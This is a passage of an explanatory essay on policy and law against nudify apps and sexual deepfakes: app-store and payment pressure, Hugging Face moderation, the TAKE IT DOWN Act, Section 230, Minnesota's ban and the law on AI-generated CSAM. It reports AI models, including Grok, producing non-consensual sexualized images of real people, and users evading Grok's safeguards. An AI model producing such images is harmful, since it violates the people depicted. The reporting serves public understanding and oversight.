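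Outside pressure changed some apps. When TTP retested two of the January apps in April, they no longer produced nudes, though they still put women in bikinis. One developer strengthened his app's filters the day he answered TTP's questions. The stores can therefore push developers to add safeguards without banning anyone, but so far they have mostly waited for others to find the problem.

Apple and Google were more lenient with Grok. After it produced millions of sexualized images in January, three Democratic senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked both companies to remove Grok and X from their stores, and neither did. Apple threatened to remove Grok, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). That threat may have contributed to X's restrictions, but regulators were also pressing X at the time. By April, the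 Grok app refused TTP's requests to undress women in uploaded photos. A small app that used Grok to generate images still complied, and its developer told TTP he had not known Grok would do this.

Apple's rules already covered nudify apps, but in October it explicitly banned them, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman notes that by early November WIRED had found a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes.

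### Cutting off payments

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swap apps, accusing the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) explains that he focused on in-app payments because he hopes Section 230 doesn't protect app stores when they take a cut of each sale. Courts have often used Section 230 to protect the stores as distributors of other people's software. A 2025 California law also widened liability for those who help others make or distribute sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

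In August 2025, a coalition of 47 attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about sexual deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the attorneys general asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for services that make these deepfakes.

Google and Apple responded quickly to Chiu's letters. Google said it had removed all five of the apps he named in its store. Apple removed three of its eight, began closing those developers' accounts, and told the developers of four other apps to fix violations or face removal, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). The companies acted on 12 of the 13 apps although no court had ruled on Chiu's legal theory.

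Websites don't depend on an app store, but most need a way to take card payments. When a customer pays, the request goes from the seller's bank, called the acquirer, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The networks usually have no contract with the website, but they set rules for acquirers and can fine an acquirer or make it drop a seller who breaks them. The acquirer can then add that seller to a shared list that other banks check before taking on a new seller. PayPal deals with sellers directly and can close their accounts.

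Farid told the Senate that payment companies should turn away any service that "primarily" hosts or makes NCII or other illegal and harmful material. He cited Pornhub and Backpage as cases where withholding payment services had brought about change.

Pornhub is the better example. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there in December 2020, after a New York Times column about videos of child abuse on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users, which made up most of its library. It had announced a ban on unverified uploads two days before the card companies acted, so the bad publicity was partly responsible. The purge didn't remove copies on other sites, and performers who sold lawful videos through Pornhub lost card payments too. Pornhub also falls outside Farid's rule, unless one thinks it "primarily" hosted illegal or harmful material.

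The case of Backpage, a classified-ads site known for sex ads, supports him much less. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments in July 2015 under pressure from Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois. The site made some ads free, took bitcoin and stayed open for almost three more years. Its chief executive later admitted disguising card payments by running them through companies that appeared unrelated. The FBI seized the site in April 2018, and much of the advertising moved to other sites, often overseas. By then, a federal appeals court had ruled that Dart's campaign violated the First Amendment, because an official may not use threats to make private companies shut down speech. Chiu has a stronger legal position than Dart, since he relies on a statute aimed at those who assist in making the images.

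Nudify sites can turn to cryptocurrency, as Backpage did, and some already accept it alongside cards. Determined buyers could then still pay. But many users are not determined, and the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed remarked on how easy the tools were to find and use. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if he has to buy cryptocurrency first.

A payment ban also leaves a gap because many of these tools are free. Of the 109 apps that failed Daffalla and colleagues' test, 48 did not require a purchase for face swaps. Some developers earn money from advertising instead. One app that TTP tested in January offered four free videos a day to users who watched a few ads.

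### Advertising and hosting

Farid wants advertisers to insist that their products never appear beside CSAM or NCII, because he thinks social media companies listen to advertisers, their real customers. This could make platforms remove abusive posts faster, but it doesn't deal with nudify developers who advertise, like the one Maiberg found on Reddit. Platforms can review those ads before running them. Chiu (2026) wrote to Meta in September about ads that TTP had found and reported to NCMEC. Refusing such ads would at least stop platforms from introducing the tools to people who weren't looking for them.

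Farid told the Senate that GitHub, the big cloud companies and network services such as Cloudflare could be "better stewards", but called this "more fraught" than action by payment companies. He gave the example of Cloudflare, which at first refused to drop the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer but did so after the violence in Charlottesville in 2017. He accepted that such groups eventually find another provider, but still thought it worth making the internet less welcoming to them.

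A cloud company that rents out computing power may know little about what its customers generate, but Hugging Face can check more easily because its Spaces are public. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to analyze the code of the most-liked Spaces that produce images or video. It found checks on the finished output in only 3% of them, and checks on prompts or uploads in none. They also tested nine leading image-editing models on an image of an AI-generated woman, and seven undressed her, although Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content without explicit consent.

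Some critics of that study replied that Hugging Face can't moderate Spaces because they run whatever code users write. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) responded in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* with a detector that flags Spaces whose output is sexual and still shows the face from the uploaded picture. This separates undressing a particular person from generating an imaginary nude. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use a framework that lets other software send them requests automatically, so Hugging Face could test most of them this way. The method depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for facial similarity, and it misses fakes of celebrities made without an uploaded photo. But it is convincing evidence that Hugging Face could at least do a first round of filtering without flagging adult material that depicts no real person.

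As with Stable Diffusion, people would keep using copies they have already downloaded. But Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that most users rely on services that run the model for them, so taking down a free demo still keeps many people from using the tool.

Another reason to act on intermediaries is that many operators are overseas. Of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, only three had developers with US addresses, whereas US courts can reach Apple and Google, which are American companies. Suing operators directly has still had some effect. In 2024 Chiu sued over 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). By June 2025 ten sites were offline, and one operator had agreed to a permanent ban and a $100,000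 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

Intermediaries can act faster than a court largely because they don't have to prove anything to a judge, but this also makes their mistakes harder to correct. Hoodline (2026) describes developers' complaints that Apple enforces its rules on sexually explicit AI tools inconsistently and without explanation, under a contract that lets it withhold money it owes them. In his testimony, Farid does not propose an appeal process for businesses that intermediaries cut off by mistake. A developer whom Apple wrongly removes may still be able to use Google's store, but a lawful adult site that loses its card payments or its host may go out of business before it can contest the decision.

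## Takedown laws, liability and the limits of existing law

Farid doesn't want to rely only on companies' willingness to cut off nudify apps. When he testified in November 2024, Virginia had extended its "revenge porn" law to synthetic images, and California, Hawaii, New York and Texas had similar restrictions, but there was no federal law. Farid asked Congress to replace this patchwork with national rules on NCII, coordinated with other countries because the internet has no borders. He also asked for changes to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply, and for more resources and training so that police could investigate and victims could get help.

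Congress acted on NCII within six months. It did not replace the state laws, however, and it left Section 230 as it was.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to post NCII and requires platforms to remove it. It is illegal to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent, whether it is a photograph or a "digital forgery". For a forgery, prosecutors must also show that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. If the image shows a minor, they must instead prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for an image of an adult and three for a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a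 crime.

The Act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. It also takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that, broadly, requires nudity or sexual activity. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026 would therefore fall outside that definition.

The removal rules are a form of notice and takedown, in which a platform must act after a victim reports an image. They work as follows:

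1. The victim, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and declares a good-faith belief that she did not consent.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

These duties apply to services that mainly host users' content and to sites that regularly publish NCII, but not to email or broadband providers. The word "identical" is a weakness because a platform could read it as excluding cropped or recompressed copies that perceptual hashing would catch.

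The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the act's criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it on May 19, 2025, and that platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces those rules.

### Farid's objections

Farid worked on early versions of the bill with two law professors, Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron. He told Scientific American that it was "a pretty good law when it started" and "a terrible law on the way out". He objects that it doesn't hold the makers of nudify apps accountable, that the 48-hour takedown deadline is far too long, and that nobody faces a penalty for a false report.

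The law's text supports Farid on the makers of nudify apps. A company that creates a fake nude and hands it to a customer has neither published it nor threatened to. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) sent 12 nudify sites letters warning of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the only specific violation in the FTC (2026) letter template is the lack of a process for requesting removal. A site could add a request form and keep making images, and the form would not help a victim whose picture a customer had already downloaded. A service that posts its own output, as Grok did on X, might count as a publisher, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company published the images knowingly.

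Farid's objection to the 48-hour limit is only partly right. He says that on the internet "everything happens in the first 90 seconds", and the 48 hours start only after the victim has found and reported the image. By then a girl's whole class may have seen it. But many images stay up and keep attracting viewers for months. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes a New Jersey man who allegedly posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes of some 90 women over about a year. The albums drew millions of views. Removing them two days after a complaint would have prevented many of those views.

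He is also right about false reports, and the missing penalty is only part of the problem. Under US copyright law, someone whose post is removed can object and have it restored, and anyone harmed by a knowingly false notice can sue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act includes neither protection, but it does protect platforms that remove an image in good faith when the facts make it look unlawful, even if it turns out to be legal. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it still carries an expected penalty of about $530. That is far more than a platform earns from almost any single post, so deleting the post is the safe choice.

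The removal duty is also broader than the crime, because it has no exception for matters of public concern. Cole (2026) notes in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that free-speech advocates expect the deadline to lead to misuse and censorship. Adult performers are an obvious target for malicious reports, since their pictures are intimate and a platform can't tell from a picture whether they agreed to publish it.

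Farid's last two objections are in tension. If platforms had two hours instead of two days, they would check requests even less carefully, and false reports would do more damage. Congress could ease the tension by adding a right of appeal and a penalty for deliberately false reports. The penalty would have to be narrow, or it might scare real victims, who already have to sign their names, away from reporting.

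### Enforcement so far

Supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act point out that prosecutors now have a federal crime to charge and victims have a deadline they can enforce. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the Act, lists the law's first results in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). NCOSE also wants Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who distribute sexual deepfakes or threaten to. As NCOSE describes it, that bill also targets perpetrators rather than the companies that supply their tools.

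The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. Cole reports that he had stalked and threatened several women and posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Those crimes probably account for most of his sentence, because the Act's maximum penalties are low. According to NCOSE, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models. The Act gave prosecutors no obvious charge against the companies behind those tools.

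In June 2026 federal agents seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site, and French police made an arrest in Nice, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Both domain names contained the word "fake", but a judge still found probable cause that the site was violating the Act. This suggests that labeling an image as fake may not exclude it from the definition of a forgery. Probable cause is a low standard, though, and a defendant could still argue otherwise at trial.

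Farid calls bills like this one "completely ineffective", which is too strong. The seizure took a large collection offline at once by targeting infrastructure, as he recommends. But the Act allows such seizures against sites that publish images, while most nudify apps only make them.

### Suing the makers

Farid would rather let victims sue. He wants a company to pay, as makers of physical products do, when its product does harm that the company "knew or should have known" would occur. Victims could win by showing that a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen the harm, even without an email in which an executive admitted knowing about the abuse.

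This test would give different results for Farid's examples. The maker of an app called "Nudify" could hardly deny knowing what it was for. xAI could perhaps have claimed surprise in the first hours after Grok's editing feature appeared, but not after days of complaints. The researchers behind pix2pix would have a much better defense, because a court would ask what they could have foreseen in 2016. A general face-swap app would be the hardest case. The outcome would depend largely on how its developer advertised it and whether a simple filter could have blocked nudity.

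To collect damages, a victim must also know which tool made the picture, and the tool's owner must have money that a court can seize. Many nudify developers are anonymous or overseas. Lawsuits are therefore a bigger threat to a company like xAI than to a small website that can close and reopen under another name.

Section 230 is a further obstacle because it prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Farid says it "most likely" doesn't cover generative AI, because the output is the company's own content and not a third party's. The statute's definitions support his view, since anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as one of its providers.

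The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has twice denied companies immunity over features they designed. In the Roommates.com case in 2008, it denied a housing website immunity for discriminatory answers that the site's questionnaire required from users. In *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021, it let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their claim concerned the product's design rather than anything a user had posted. Neither case involved generative AI, however.

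An AI company can argue that the user chose the photo and wrote the request, and that its software is a neutral tool like any photo editor. This defense is reasonable when a user pastes one picture onto another, but much weaker for a nudify app, because the model generates the naked body. Farid's "most likely" seems about the right level of confidence.

xAI has already faced a suit of the kind he wants. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued the company in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok had made of her, and her lawyer argued that Grok was not a reasonably safe product. xAI, meanwhile, blames its users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes that it has begun suing people who it says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images. A user's guilt would not necessarily clear the company, though,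 since courts can hold more than one party responsible for the same injury.

If Farid is right about Section 230, victims can sue the makers of nudify apps without Congress changing the law. The reform he wants would mainly affect social media companies, which host images that users made elsewhere.

### Laws aimed at the tools

Minnesota has tried to make toolmakers legally responsible through a law that took effect on August 1, 2026, which MPR News describes as the first of its kind in the country. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The ban applies even if nobody publishes the image. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000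 and that victims can sue for damages.

xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment because it is "content-based" and overbroad. Courts usually uphold a content-based restriction only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn, and they can strike down a law that also bans a substantial amount of lawful speech. According to Gizmodo, xAI argues that a company could break the law without intending any harm, and that the ban could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. One of its examples is an AI image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. TechSpot reports another of its arguments, that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. That assumes the maximum penalty for every image.

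xAI has support from people who dislike its product. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, says that people should shun nudify apps and Grok's bikini pictures, but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Most of xAI's examples are really complaints about the drafting. Legislators could meet them by limiting the ban to sexual images made without consent and exempting satire. The size of the penalty would remain a problem, because a company that risks $500,000 whenever its filter fails has good reason to block many lawful images as well.

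The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in court that legislatures "are not powerless" to stop the tools behind these images, and that xAI had alleged only financial harm. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue.

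MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) makes clear that Frank's ruling did not decide the First Amendment question, and an earlier MPR News report (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex". On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above him, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it does not resolve the constitutional issues either.

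The law had some effect before the hold. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in the state by the time Frank ruled. Large penalties can evidently lead a company with a lot to lose to change its product, even while it fights the law in court.

xAI's free-speech argument could also cause it trouble elsewhere. If it says that Grok's images are its own protected expression, it will struggle to tell a victim's lawyer that they are someone else's content under Section 230. It can avoid the contradiction by claiming to defend its users' speech, but then it has to explain how much of each image the user really created.

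The United Kingdom relies less on victims' reports. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Farid recommended to Congress as part of a "road map", requires platforms to assess the risk that illegal content will appear on their services and take steps to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The act also made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, and a 2025 law extended this to creating them or asking someone else to. In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban nudify tools. The First Amendment makes rules this broad harder to adopt in the United States.

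### Whether existing law covers synthetic child abuse images

Farid asked for far less new law on CSAM. He told the Senate that existing legislation "should be sufficient", whether or not the material was made with AI, and that the main problems were overstretched police and inactive social media companies. He cited section 2252A of the federal criminal code, which he said covers images "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor engaging in sexual conduct.

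Under section 2252A of the federal criminal code, a defendant charged with a child pornography offense can generally escape conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to produce the image. The defense doesn't apply to an image altered to show an identifiable child, so the section covers a fake nude of a real classmate much better than a picture of a child who doesn't exist.

Congress wrote the law this way because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The government can ban real CSAM even when it is not legally obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. The justices held that this reasoning did not apply to virtual images, which record no crime. They also rejected the government's arguments that such images encourage abusers and that realistic fakes would make it too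 hard to prosecute people for real ones.

For images of imaginary children, prosecutors therefore use section 1466A, which covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. To find a work obscene, a jury must decide that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Realistic images of young children being abused will usually meet that test, but obscenity law has an exception for material people keep at home.

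That exception decided part of a Wisconsin case. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to make hyper-realistic sexual images of young children and of sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images but let the other charges stand. In *United States v. Anderegg*, Circuit Judge Lee (2026) traces the dismissal to *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 Supreme Court case that protects private possession of obscenity at home. In 1990 the Court allowed states to punish home possession of CSAM, but that case concerned real children.

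The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against it. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that the three judges were unanimous and that their ruling covers only images that do not depict a particular child. The ruling applies in the Seventh Circuit's three states, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

| Image | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
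|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Image altered to show an identifiable child | Crime | Crime under the statute |
| Realistic image of a child who does not exist | Crime if obscene | Protected, even if obscene |

Prosecutors can still charge someone who generates obscene images at home with producing them, and someone who gets them from another person with receiving them. Anderegg still faces charges of production and distribution. The ruling mainly helps people found with such images when prosecutors cannot prove where the images came from. It also gives defendants a reason to claim that the children in their collections are not real, which prosecutors may find harder to disprove as image models improve.

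One of the three judges accepted that precedent required the result but wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance (Mealey's, *7th Circuit*, 2026). *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Farid testified before either court had ruled. His claim remains largely true of making and distributing CSAM and of any image that shows a real child, but at least in those three states, it no longer holds for the private possession of images of children who do not exist.
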